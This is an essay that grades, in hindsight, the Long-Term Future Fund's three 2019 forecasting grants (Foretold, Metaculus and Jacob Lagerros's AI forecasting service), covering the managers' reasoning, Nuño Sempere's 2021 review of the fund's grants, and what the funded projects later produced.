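# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 forecasting grants, graded in hindsight

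## Why the fund paid for three forecasting projects

The Long-Term Future Fund is a pool of donations for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In 2019 volunteers managed it under the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The managers recommended grants, and CEA made the final decision on each payment. In its April 2019 round the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, of which $167,000 (19 per cent) went to three forecasting projects. Ozzie Gooen, a software developer, received $70,000 for a new website called Foretold. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, received $70,000 for Metaculus, a site he had co-founded that already had thousands of users. Jacob Lagerros received $27,000 for a service that would let AI safety researchers put questions to skilled forecasters.

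All three projects depended on a forecasting platform, a website where people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcome is known. Someone first has to turn a vague question, such as "Will AI advance quickly?", into one with a checkable answer, such as "Will a program pass this named test before 2021?" Forecasters call this step operationalisation. Users then enter their probabilities, which the site can combine into a group forecast. When the date arrives, someone decides how the question came out (the resolution) and the site calculates the scores. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Over many questions, the scores show whose probabilities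 deserve trust.

### How the managers chose

Five managers voted in the round: Matt Fallshaw, Oliver Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. They took applications for about a month, then reopened for two more weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report. The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the public write-up explaining it. Habryka wrote all three for the forecasting projects, so the published reasons are his, and the other four managers may not have shared them.

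He described the selection process in the comments under the version that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. First, the managers and two advisers each scored the applications from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet, mostly independently, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls to discuss every application that had at least one supporter. Between calls, they met some applicants, contacted references and debated the harder disagreements in pairs. Scores changed considerably during this process. Nearly every successful application had two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

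Some of the managers disliked the results of this method, and Habryka agreed that it leaned too far towards consensus. Five scores of +1 add up to 5, while one +5 and four scores of −1 add up to 1, so an application that every manager finds vaguely good beats one that a single manager thinks outstanding. Late in the round they tried a second method, in which each manager proposed grants for 15 per cent of the budget and for 45 per cent of it. The 15 per cent proposals went through unless another manager vetoed them. The managers then added up the 45 per cent proposals until the money ran out. They used this second method, which gave almost the same list as the first, with one grant added and one dropped.

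So Habryka was probably not the only manager who supported the forecasting grants. The managers recommended $923,150 in total, including two grants that private donors later funded. Fifteen per cent of that is about $138,000, which is less than the combined cost of the three forecasting grants, and Habryka was also the main advocate for several other grants. Some of the money must have come through the 45 per cent proposals or from a colleague's allowance.

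The managers' main constraint was time. They received close to 100 applications. Habryka estimated that properly checking an applicant whom nobody on the team knew took at least five extra hours and often ten, and he expected the average grant to such an applicant to do net harm without that check. He put the extra work for the whole pool at 250 to 500 hours, in addition to the about 80 hours the managers already spent on the round, and he did not think people with other full-time jobs could do it. The managers therefore passed over some plans that looked good because they could not judge the person behind them. Habryka acknowledged that this favoured people who had already had some contact with the team.

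### The case for forecasting platforms

Habryka did not have time to set out his full view of forecasting and said he hoped to write a separate post about it. He gave a short version in the write-up of Gooen's grant and referred readers of the other two write-ups to it.

Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that people who want to improve the long-term future are confused about what counts as progress and which problems need solving. He argued that to get anywhere, many people have to be able to work on a problem together and keep a record of what they have settled so far. Online platforms can let them do that, and he thought many easy improvements to such platforms had not been made. He had gone to work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum for the same reason. He thought there was already some evidence that forecasting platforms work. He cited recent work by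 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which he took to show that a simple prediction platform can outperform government institutions such as the CIA. He also cited older work by the economist Robin Hanson on prediction markets, where people trade on how events will turn out.

Only the last of these steps rests on measured results, which are about accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the questions, recruit the forecasters and keep the score. But a researcher worried about AI has to think up the questions, many of which concern distant events and won't resolve soon, and then has to let the answers change a decision. Tetlock's findings don't show whether researchers will do either. They are a decent reason to try, which is roughly how Habryka used them.

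Habryka's biggest concern was that people might not use the tools. Trike Apps, where fellow fund manager Matt Fallshaw had a team, had built PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, but struggled to get people to use it. Gooen's own previous project was Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution instead of a single number. Habryka thought it was well made and in some respects innovative, but it too had faltered, with few users and little interest from industry. By contrast, the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting group that grew out of Tetlock's research, seemed to him to have a steady group of forecasters.

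He was fairly relaxed about this record. He wrote that building good platforms would involve many failures, and that one should not read too much into the empty ones. This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. It is a respectable policy, but it makes the decision hard to fault afterwards, because most projects funded this way are expected to fail. Three grants are too few to settle whether the policy is right, but they can show whether the particular hopes and fears in the write-ups were justified.

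### The three grants

Gooen had already received $20,000 from the fund in the previous round. He wanted more because engineers are expensive and he could not offer one a secure job without funding guaranteed for longer. Habryka described the $70,000 as pay for a software engineer to work with Gooen on Foretold, which takes forecasts as whole probability distributions. Gooen himself expected to spend most of the money on programming, but across several lines of work, because he thought the important ones would emerge in time. One of these was Ken, a tool to help organisations keep structured data, something like a private version of Wikidata. The main technical problem he named for Foretold was scale, since a site with more than 1,000 open questions needs a different interface and back end from a site with fifty. He also reported that members of several organisations wanted to use Foretold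 once it had certain features, and that no existing system suited them.

Much of Habryka's reasoning concerned Gooen himself. The two had talked often, and Habryka thought highly of Gooen's judgement in this field. He also liked that Gooen published his thinking as he went, because other people could build on it even if the platform, Foretold, found no users.

Metaculus, by contrast, already existed and worked. In his application, Aguirre reported about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions, or roughly 12 predictions per user and 120 per question. He asked for $150,000 to pay for two expansions. The first was a set of social features: private messages and notifications, private groups, incentives for sharing information, and a way to follow other people's predictions so that small teams could form around a question. The second, more ambitious expansion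 would let users record links between questions, from a simple request for an alert when the forecast on a related question moved to logical relations such as "Y happens only if X happens". The site would use these links to build a network in which news about one event altered the probabilities of others.

Habryka thought Metaculus had provided a valuable service for some years, through its forecasts and by giving people a place to practise and prove their skill. He found the team unusually helpful to organisations working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. But he recommended $70,000, less than half of the request. He did not know Aguirre well, and he worried that nobody worked on Metaculus full time. He believed projects like this go much better with one champion who can commit to them fully, which Aguirre did not seem able to do. He also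 saw Metaculus as a competitor of the Good Judgment Project with far less money and fewer people. A major purpose of the grant was to let Metaculus hire a champion, ideally one who could also program or design interfaces, although Aguirre's team could spend the money as they saw fit. If Metaculus found a competent person, Habryka could imagine strongly recommending the full sum. He admitted that he had not investigated Metaculus thoroughly.

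Lagerros received the smallest grant, and the fund examined it least. He proposed a private platform that would give AI safety and policy researchers direct access to people as good as superforecasters, Tetlock's name for the best performers in his tournaments. The forecasters would be newcomers to effective altruism who had excellent calibration (events they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time) and less valuable uses for their time than the researchers had. EA Grants, another CEA programme, had already paid him a half-time salary, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which funds work on existential risk, had covered project expenses. He then left a master's programme to work on the project full time, and the change caused logistical trouble with his other funders. He asked the fund to cover food, board, travel and some financial runway for the coming year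 or so.

Habryka gave three reasons for approving the grant: his view of forecasting platforms applied here too; Lagerros had been around the community for about three years, written thoughtful essays and helped run a conference competently; and the Berkeley initiative and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, had checked the project. Habryka wrote that he had not assessed the grant in detail and was filling a gap that the others had left. This saved scarce time and was sensible for a $27,000 grant. But the public case for the grant is thin, because the decision relied on other people's checks, which the write-up does not reproduce.

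### The objection that the projects overlapped

The forum post drew well over 200 comments, and several readers wondered whether the fund was paying for the same thing more than once. One commenter who reviewed the whole discussion listed redundancy among similar forecasting projects as one of a handful of unresolved concerns. This commenter also tried to count the grants that neither individual donors nor large foundations would otherwise have found or funded, as a rough measure of what difference the fund had made. On a generous count, 20 of the 23 recommended grants met this test, including all three forecasting projects. A cautious count removed grants that had drawn repeated criticism, leaving 16. It excluded Metaculus, partly because some readers would have preferred an investment to a gift, but kept Lagerros's grant. Keeping that grant seems too lenient, given that two other funders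 had already paid for his project.

Another commenter asked how Foretold differed from Mosaic, an application made by Ought, a non-profit that received $50,000 in the same round. Habryka replied under the Long-Term Future Fund post that Gooen had been the main developer of Mosaic's first version, so some resemblance was natural. He thought both grants were probably worth making and expected the two organisations to coordinate well enough to avoid most duplicated effort. Gooen replied that Mosaic splits a large problem into tiny pieces of text for people to work on, whereas his application, Foretold, asks people for probabilities of future events and lets them share their reasoning separately. He thought hardly anyone who saw both would consider them equivalent.

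The same commenter asked why Gooen did not start a company. Gooen answered that he had considered it with Guesstimate but concluded that the versions likely to sell, such as a tool for property firms, would be useless for effective altruism. He was doing the work as research at the Future of Humanity Institute and had no plans to make money from it in the foreseeable future. This protected the project's purpose, but it also removed one source of the pressure to find users, which was what worried Habryka.

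Neither reply addresses the overlap between Foretold, Metaculus and Lagerros's service, but the write-ups suggest that the three projects had different roles. Metaculus was helping Lagerros and a collaborator, Ben Goldhaber, set up a private copy of its site for questions about AI, and Lagerros was also working with Gooen. On this reading, one grant went to new software, one to an established crowd of forecasters, and one to somebody who would bring researchers and forecasters together. This answers the charge of duplication fairly well. It is less reassuring to a donor who wants to spread risk, because all three projects would tend to fail if busy people didn't want numerical forecasts or didn't act on them.

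### What would count as success

A reader asked Habryka whether he planned to follow up on the grants and what success would look like for each. He replied that he would like to follow up, but the managers lacked the time. For now, he would look closely at a grant when its recipient applied for another, which he expected many to do. He did not define success for the individual grants, so the expectations below come from what the applicants proposed and what Habryka hoped or feared in the Long-Term Future Fund report.

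| Grant | Expectation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gooen, $70,000 | He hires an engineer, and Foretold gains the features that testers asked for | Gooen's request |
| Gooen | Foretold copes with more than 1,000 open questions at a time | Gooen's plan |
| Gooen | The organisations that showed interest adopt it and keep using it | Gooen's plan; Habryka's main worry |
| Gooen | Other people build on his published ideas, even if Foretold fails | Habryka's fallback |
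| Aguirre, $70,000 | Metaculus finds a capable full-time leader | Habryka's main condition |
| Aguirre | The site gains private groups, messaging and a way to follow forecasters | Aguirre's request |
| Aguirre | Users can link questions into a network that passes on new information | Aguirre's request |
| Aguirre | Activity grows from 10,000 users and 120,000 predictions, despite the Good Judgment Project | Aguirre's figures; Habryka's doubt |
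| Lagerros, $27,000 | He works on the project full time for about a year | Lagerros's request |
| Lagerros | A private platform opens, and AI safety and policy researchers put questions to it | Lagerros's plan |
| Lagerros | Forecasters with good records answer, at little cost in the researchers' time | Lagerros's plan |

The items about hiring and features are the easiest to check but matter least, since PredictionBook and Guesstimate had already shown that a working product can go unused. Whether people used the projects is a better test. Gooen and Aguirre both wrote in their applications that they also aimed to improve decisions. Evidence for that is likely to be thinnest, because the people who run a platform can count its users but seldom learn what anyone did with a forecast.

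## What the 2021 review graded and what it left out

Habryka had told readers that the fund's managers lacked the time to follow up on their grants. In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher outside the fund, made a first attempt to do so in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He graded 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He published no grades for Foretold, Metaculus or Lagerros's service.

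### How Sempere graded

Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and judged what he found. He wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. He contacted few people, partly to save effort and partly to see how much an outsider could learn that way. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something visible.

Sempere sorted the grants into five categories, such as "more successful than expected". A reader asked whether he was comparing the results with what the fund had expected, what he would have expected when the grant was made, or what he expected from donations of this kind in general. Sempere replied that he would have liked to use a common unit of benefit per dollar, but that this was impractical for grants in such different fields. Instead, he had asked whether each grant achieved the purpose in the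 fund's write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. This test is fair to grantees who change course for good reasons, but it leaves a lot to the grader's judgement. Sempere had also seen only the fund's published reasons for the grants, not the applications.

Sempere published two gradings as examples. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he had made since averaged 107,000. Sempere graded the grant "more successful than expected", though he considered it more important whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change. Vyacheslav Matyuhin had received $50,000 for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow. Matyuhin reported that the money kept it open until 2020, that it then became financially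 independent, and that it was running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere graded this grant "as successful as expected".

So one grade is based on a public count and the other largely on the grantee's own account. Sempere could have graded Metaculus in much the same way, using its numbers of users and predictions, but he would have had the same doubt about whether the activity did any good.

### The success rate

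| Outcome | Funding | Share of funding | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

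Sempere summed this up as "a 30 to 40% success rate". He did not show how he got the figure, and his table supports a higher one. If the top two categories count as success, 11 of 23 grants succeeded (48 per cent), or 11 of 17 (65 per cent) without the six grants he knew very little about. The 11 successful grants received $325,750. That is 63 per cent of the money without those six grants and 41 per cent with them, which is the only one of the four rates close to his range.

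The six unknowns matter because they received more money than any other category. The success rate by number of grants stays at 48 per cent if all six failed and rises to 74 per cent if all six succeeded. Sempere at first took silence for failure, but when he followed up on some grants he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. He still thought silence was some evidence of failure, because people who succeed are more likely to write about it. Suppose that half of all projects succeed, and that 80 per cent of the successes leave a public trace but only 30 per cent of the failures do. Out of 100 projects, 10 successes and 35 failures will be silent, so a silent project has a 22 per cent chance of having succeeded. A reader accepted this reasoning but thought that an evaluator writing about a single project should say only that it was unclear what had happened, since the grantee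 might have fallen ill or found better work. That seems right for a published verdict on a named person, but it is less helpful to a donor, who has to guess whether the project succeeded.

Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. That would favour Aguirre, whose site was already running. The pattern is harder to apply to Gooen, who had plenty of experience building forecasting tools, but not ones that many people used.

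### Which five grants are missing

Sempere left another five grants, worth $195,000, out of the table because of "a perceived conflict of interest", and did not name them. The main conflict was clearly with Gooen, who had suggested the review and worked with Sempere, so Sempere was right not to grade Gooen's grants. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, the fund gave Sempere $41,337 for a year of independent research, partly on forecasting with Gooen and partly on when philanthropists should spend their money, with Phil Trammell, a researcher at Oxford.

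But the same grant created another conflict, which Sempere did not mention in the 2021 review. He was reviewing the fund during the year for which it had paid him, which gave him a reason not to offend its managers. Matt Wage, one of the five managers who had voted in April 2019, wrote up Sempere's grant, and Habryka and Toner were still managers too. There is little sign that the conflict softened his grades, since his summary of the success rate was harsher than his own table. The fund had published the grant, so it was not a secret, but he could easily have disclosed it in a sentence.

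The fund's own lists make it possible to guess which grants Sempere excluded. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report lists five grants worth $95,500, including Gooen's earlier $20,000 for an online forecasting community. In April 2019 the managers recommended another 23 grants worth $923,150, bringing the total to 28 grants worth $1,018,650. Sempere's 23 graded and five excluded grants also make 28, so he apparently counted everything the managers recommended, including the two grants that private donors ended up paying for. His dollar figures, however, add up to $998,650, which is $20,000 short of the fund's total.

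This paragraph is inferred from the grant amounts. Four of the April grants add up to $195,000: Gooen's $70,000, Metaculus's $70,000, Lagerros's $27,000 and the $28,000 that the managers had recommended for Mikhail Yagudin, who wanted to give copies of a novel to participants in mathematics olympiads. Without these four, the full list has 24 grants worth $823,650. Sempere graded 23 worth $803,650. Excluding one more grant, of $20,000, would explain the difference, and Gooen's 2018 grant is the obvious candidate. If so, Sempere excluded five grants worth $215,000 and forgot to add the smallest to his total.

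The grant amounts offer some further support. Only seven of the 28 grants are not multiples of $5,000, including Lagerros's and Yagudin's. Sempere's total of $803,650 must include both of their grants or neither, given that he graded Miles's $39,000 grant.

This does not prove the list, because two other grants in the April round were also for $20,000, and other sets of five could fit. It is also unclear why Yagudin's grant would have raised a conflict. Sempere wrote that he also avoided grants if people had told him things about them without expecting an evaluation. The 23 and the five account for every grant, so any such grants are presumably among the five, and Yagudin's may have been one. Gooen's grant was almost certainly excluded, and the grants to Metaculus and Lagerros very likely were too, though this is unconfirmed. If the inference is right, Sempere never reached verdicts on the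 three forecasting projects, so his private document doesn't contain any either.

### What a success rate shows about hits-based giving

Sempere was partly disappointed by the success rate he found, but he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that, with so many successes, the fund was probably taking too little. Another set aside the six grants with unknown outcomes, counted six results above expectations, five in line with them and six below, and concluded that the managers had judged their grants' chances well. That conclusion treats Sempere's sense of each grant's purpose as if it were the managers' own forecast, but they had published no such forecasts.

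Sempere worked through a case in which a low success rate can be good news. In the example, a fund chooses between sure things, worth 1 unit of benefit each, and risky grants, which turn out to be either duds worth nothing or golden tickets worth 100. If one risky grant in twenty is a golden ticket, the average risky grant is worth 5. A run of failures then suggests that the managers are choosing risky grants over sure things, which raises the expected value of the grants whose results are still unknown.

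Sempere doubted that real grants look like this. He thought projects rarely either win everything or produce nothing, and that grants lead to many small successes and a few enormous ones. In that case, repeated failure should lower one's opinion of a grantee and some success should raise it. His correspondent agreed about individual grantees but worried about how managers choose them. If managers prefer projects that look safe and familiar, they could achieve a good success rate through many modest successes but miss the rare grant that would have been worth more than all the others together.

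Sempere's categories do not measure how large a benefit was, so the table cannot settle this argument. A reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99 per cent of all the value, even one marked "not as successful as hoped for". Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was among the things he liked least about his post. Readers also wanted a category for extraordinary successes and comparisons with other funders. Without those comparisons, nobody can say whether 48 per cent is high or low.

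The gap is even larger for the forecasting grants, which made up about 16 per cent of everything the managers had recommended over the two rounds. If one of them had turned out to be the big success that was supposed to make up for the failures, the table would very probably not include it.

### Why the verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote a grant-by-grant version and shared it with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. In *Measure is unceasing* (2021) he listed five ways to publish it, from releasing every evaluation to releasing only the totals. He settled on the totals and the two examples, one about a fairly public figure and one about a person whose permission he had asked.

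His reasons were mostly about the grantees. A public verdict could feel unfair or stressful to them, and people who had produced nothing might be treated badly for it, even though most of them had taken a reasonable risk in good faith. His evaluations were also speculative, and an error could do disproportionate harm to the grantee. On the other hand, he thought readers would learn more from the full version and could correct its mistakes.

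The replies were mostly about how to publish more without doing that harm. One person suggested letting grantees veto publication of their own evaluations, with Sempere reporting only whether the hidden verdict was good or bad. Another recommended showing drafts to organisations first, since small factual errors annoy them and damage the evaluator's credibility. Sempere saw the point but thought it would add a lot of work. A third said that twenty frank evaluations published together are easier to take than one published alone, because nobody is singled out. Another concern was that public grading would discourage people from applying, especially to a fund that backs speculative projects. At least one 2019 grantee was happy for Sempere to publish the verdict.

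These concerns are strongest for an individual living on a small grant, which describes Lagerros fairly well, and weak for an organisation like Metaculus. Sempere wrote in *Measure is unceasing* that organisations and public figures seemed "generally 'fair game'", whether the verdict was good or bad. So an evaluator with no ties to Gooen or the other grantees could have graded Metaculus, and privacy need not have stopped them from publishing the grade.

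### Later evaluations

The head of EA Funds, the programme that includes the fund, welcomed the review and raised the idea of paying $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, regardless of its conclusions. But no later public evaluation appears to grade the three forecasting grants individually.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, later assessed the fund as a whole. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it recommended the fund as top-rated and allocated it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. One reason was the quality of the people applying for grants. That was advice about where to give in 2023, and the fund had changed a great deal by then. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a retrospective by a former insider. The insider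 had no particular reason to think grant quality had declined, but wrote mostly about slow and unreliable service to applicants. For the fund's impact, the insider referred readers to its payout reports and grants database, which are better sources for what the managers hoped than for what happened afterwards.

The fund came closest to giving its own verdict when it made a second grant to Metaculus, of $65,000, in March 2020. Habryka had said he would look closely at a grant when its recipient applied for another, so the second grant suggests that the managers were at least satisfied with the first year. Neither Gooen nor Lagerros received another grant from the fund in the rounds up to November 2020, but this is weak evidence about their projects, since they may have had other funding or not applied.

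## What Foretold and Lagerros's AI forecasting project produced

Neither project has a published evaluation, so the best evidence is what Gooen and Lagerros released and who used it. Gooen built a working website that attracted little visible use and no longer runs. Lagerros and his collaborator Ben Goldhaber wrote tools for asking better questions about AI, but there is little sign that AI safety researchers came to rely on the service Lagerros had proposed. A 2019 experiment that drew on both projects produced the most interesting result of either.

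### What Foretold could do

Gooen released Foretold in 2019 as a semi-public beta for readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum. In his launch post, *Introducing Foretold.io*, he described it as a general-purpose registry of predictions, where people could write questions, make forecasts, record the answers and receive scores.

Foretold's main novelty was that users could forecast a full probability distribution. Most forecasting sites asked for the probability of a yes or no, or accepted only simple curves. Someone using Foretold to forecast the number of replies to a survey could type a range such as "500 to 2000", and the site turned it into probabilities for every possible number. It stored each forecast as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the answer will be at or below each value. The curve could take any shape, so users could enter a forecast that the number would be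 either very low or very high, but nothing in between. Gooen adapted the forecast editor from Guesstimate, his earlier spreadsheet.

Foretold also let groups set up public or private communities, each with its own questions. Gooen had talked to several effective altruist organisations that made forecasts internally, and almost all used Google Docs. He thought the lack of easy private groups was one of the main things holding them back. Programmers could write bots that made forecasts through the site's interface and received their own scores. The code was open source, so anyone could run a separate copy.

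A reader of the launch post asked how Foretold differed from Metaculus. Gooen answered that Metaculus was a bit like one optimised workflow for one long list of questions, while he had designed Foretold for trying out different forecasting methods. Foretold also showed members each other's predictions, which Metaculus hid. He admitted that splitting people into communities made it harder to direct them to a central set of valuable questions. When it came to adding his features to an existing platform, he said he had found it very hard to join a group and get it to change its priorities. His reply is a fair answer to readers who thought the fund was paying for the same thing twice, but building a separate platform meant that Foretold had to find its own forecasters.

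### Who used it and what it cost

By the launch, Gooen had raised $90,000 from the fund over two grants and spent about $25,000, mostly on programming and design. The first grant, of $20,000, would have covered most of that, so the $70,000 grant of April 2019 could have paid for very little of the beta's software, though having it may have made Gooen more willing to spend. He had used contractors for much of the work and was still looking for engineers. He does not appear to have published how he spent the other $65,000.

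In his application, quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund report, Gooen planned to judge his short-term progress partly by user activity, but no figures for Foretold's users or forecasts seem to be public. The launch post lists only some personal questions, internal forecasts at the Future of Humanity Institute, a tournament on the results of a coming survey of effective altruists, and a few small experiments. The only organisation on that list is the institute, where Gooen worked. If any of the other organisations that had shown interest adopted Foretold, there is no obvious public record of it.

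Metaforecast, a later project of Gooen's, gives a rough idea of how Foretold was doing. It was a search engine for forecasts from many platforms, led by Sempere with Gooen's support. According to *Introducing Metaforecast*, of Foretold's questions, it included only those from selected communities and gave them two stars for robustness. Metaculus questions also got two stars if they had fewer than 100 forecasts, but four if they had more than 300. The people who made this comparison had good reason to favor Foretold.

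Gooen does not seem to have explained publicly why he stopped working on Foretold. The reason was probably that too few people wanted to use it, as Habryka had feared. In *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, a LessWrong writer known as Vaniver told Gooen that prediction markets are fairly easy to run, but many of the places that could benefit from them don't adopt them, and that this isn't because of a shortage of software engineers. If the same was true of Foretold, a grant meant to pay for an engineer addressed the wrong problem. Foretold was also slow for recording quick predictions, which was most of what PredictionBook's users did.

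### From Foretold to Squiggle

Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019, and its work gradually moved from collecting forecasts to helping people write estimates. Its main later product was Squiggle, a small programming language for calculating with probability distributions. Someone estimating the cost of a project can enter a range for each part, and Squiggle calculates a distribution for the total. It keeps the "5 to 20" notation of Guesstimate and Foretold. Squiggle may have lasted when Foretold did not because a researcher can benefit from it alone on the first day, whereas a forecasting platform is of little use until other people join.

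QURI stayed small. Sempere worked there full time on research for a few years, followed by an engineer who worked on Squiggle, and for the last year the staff was mainly Gooen. On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. He was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He also mentioned QURI's limited budget for computing and his growing concern that advanced AI might arrive soon. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, a site for sharing Squiggle models, would stay online, and QURI had enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. Foretold and Metaforecast had not worked "for some time", and QURI would now formally close them.

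Foretold did badly compared with what was expected of it in 2019. Gooen built most of the features he had promised, but there is no evidence that the site ever had to handle 1,000 open questions at once or that outside organisations kept using it. Habryka's fallback argument for the grant, that Gooen's published ideas would be valuable, held up better. QURI published more than 90 posts on the EA Forum, and Gooen reported that impactful researchers still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, although he gave no numbers. Guesstimate has outlived Foretold, even though it was one of Habryka's two examples of a good tool that had failed to find users.

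It is uncertain how much credit the fund can take for this. QURI's other donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. On the most generous reading, the 2019 money gave Gooen a start, and the useful product was the institute he went on to build. But he had not asked the fund to pay for Squiggle, and he might well have found the money elsewhere.

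### Lagerros's tools for writing questions about AI

Lagerros and Goldhaber, working as Parallel Forecast, ran Metaculus AI, a separate copy of Metaculus for questions about AI. Writing questions for it convinced them that operationalisation was an unsolved problem and that a single question could take many hours to write.

One of their examples begins with the question "Will there be a slow take-off?", meaning roughly whether AI will transform the world gradually. The question matters but is too vague to score. A checkable version is whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one, but that could take decades to resolve. A third version is whether, by the end of 2020, a program could play the video game StarCraft II as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar while using less than $10,000 of computing. Forecasters can get a score on that quickly, but the answer is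 only weak evidence about whether take-off will be slow.

Lagerros and Goldhaber also thought the field would need a great many questions. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had about 140 articles in its archive. If that was a tenth of what it needed, and each article contained one to 30 uncertain claims, there would be 1,400 to 42,000 claims to forecast. The Good Judgment Project had answered about 500 questions in four years. The estimate is very rough, but even its low end is far more questions than people could write from scratch.

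Their answer was a set of three public tools, which they introduced in a series called *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*.

The AI Forecasting Dictionary standardised terms that question writers kept having to define. For example, it counted a job as automatable once a machine could outperform the median employee, trained for up to six months, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. By that definition, lift operators were automatable in 2019 but ambulance drivers were not. Writers could tag a question with the Dictionary's version number so that later changes to a definition would not alter what people had already forecast.

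The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was to be a group of volunteer AI researchers who would resolve questions that have no simple factual answer. Suppose that in 2000 someone predicted that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. The methods probably existed by then, but if nobody had built the program, the forecast would be wrong on a strict reading. Forecasters would then have to guess what researchers would choose to work on, rather than what they could do, which was the interesting question. The council would instead judge whether a competent team could have succeeded. It could also compare results on different tests, or give an opinion on how promising a line of research looked.

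The last tool was a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed rules for resolution and advice on common mistakes. One mistake was writing a rule that an irrelevant event could satisfy. For example, "Will an AI lab have been nationalised by 2024?" might resolve as yes because the US government had rescued General Motors, which had a self-driving car division. Another was choosing a bad threshold. Asking when machines could do 100 per cent of jobs might produce a much later date than asking about 99.999 per cent, because of a few strange jobs of little interest.

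### A question about school mathematics

One entry in the database asked whether a neural model would score at least 70 per cent on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. Lagerros and Goldhaber gave three ways for the answer to be yes. A credible report could show such a score on the tasks in a 2019 DeepMind paper. The council could decide that a competent lab would be 95 per cent likely to reach that score if it tried. Or the council could decide, with 95 per cent confidence, that a result on some other test was equally impressive. These rules kept the question from failing just because researchers had lost interest in DeepMind's tasks. Lagerros and Goldhaber rated the question's robustness as high.

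But the rules were still ambiguous. DeepMind's best model had already scored about 76 per cent on new problems of the kinds it had trained on, about 50 per cent on a harder set, and 14 out of 40 on questions from real British school exams. The answer was already yes when the question was written if the "set of tasks" meant the easiest of these, but the model was only halfway to the required score if it meant the real exam. No resolution appears to be public, so it is unclear which reading would have been used. Two of the three routes to a yes also depended on a council existing and being willing to meet when the date came.

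### What happened to the tools and the service

It is unclear whether the council ever issued a verdict. Parallel Forecast set up a request form and a register of decisions, and offered the council's services to any forecasting project, but no later project seems to have reported using them. Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote that David Manheim, another forecasting researcher, was developing the Dictionary further.

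Metaculus AI seems to have gradually become inactive. By the end of 2020, Metaculus was running a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in rewards, according to *2020 Forecasting in Review*. There is no clear evidence that the tournament used the 76 questions, although they were free to copy.

The problems did not go away, though. In 2023, Open Philanthropy commissioned a new list, *AI safety forecasting questions*, which relied on a "resolution council" for many of its entries. Lagerros and Goldhaber had proposed the same device four years earlier, but it is uncertain whether the idea came from them. The list described Metaculus's earlier AI tournament as having seen "bounded success". Metaculus's *Future of AI* (2024) drew on another set of questions, from the research group Arb Research. People were still paying for new questions to be written from scratch, which suggests that Lagerros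 and Goldhaber had chosen a real problem but that their solution had not become the standard one.

The fund's contribution is hard to isolate. Its grant covered Lagerros's living costs, while the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative paid the project's expenses and, according to Lagerros and Goldhaber, funded the Dictionary. The fund therefore paid for Lagerros's time rather than a particular tool. That time may have mattered, since he had said he could only really succeed by working on the project full time. But other funders had already backed the project, so the grant's counterfactual effect could be anything from a few months of less worry to the survival of the whole project.

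Besides tools for question writers, Lagerros had promised a service for AI safety and policy researchers. Metaculus AI had forecasters and some forecasts, but no researcher seems to have described changing a decision because of it. Lagerros later joined Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and served on QURI's board, as did Goldhaber.

### Predicting what a researcher would conclude

The 2019 experiment came closest to testing Lagerros's plan. It ran on Foretold, and according to *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, some of the experiment's organisers had also set up the Resolution Council. Both were based on the idea that when a question has no simple answer, a trusted person can judge it and forecasters can try to predict the judgement. If forecasters can do that well, the judge needs to examine only a few randomly chosen questions. The forecasters don't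 know which ones, so they have a reason to work on them all. In principle, ten judgements could support forecasts on a hundred questions.

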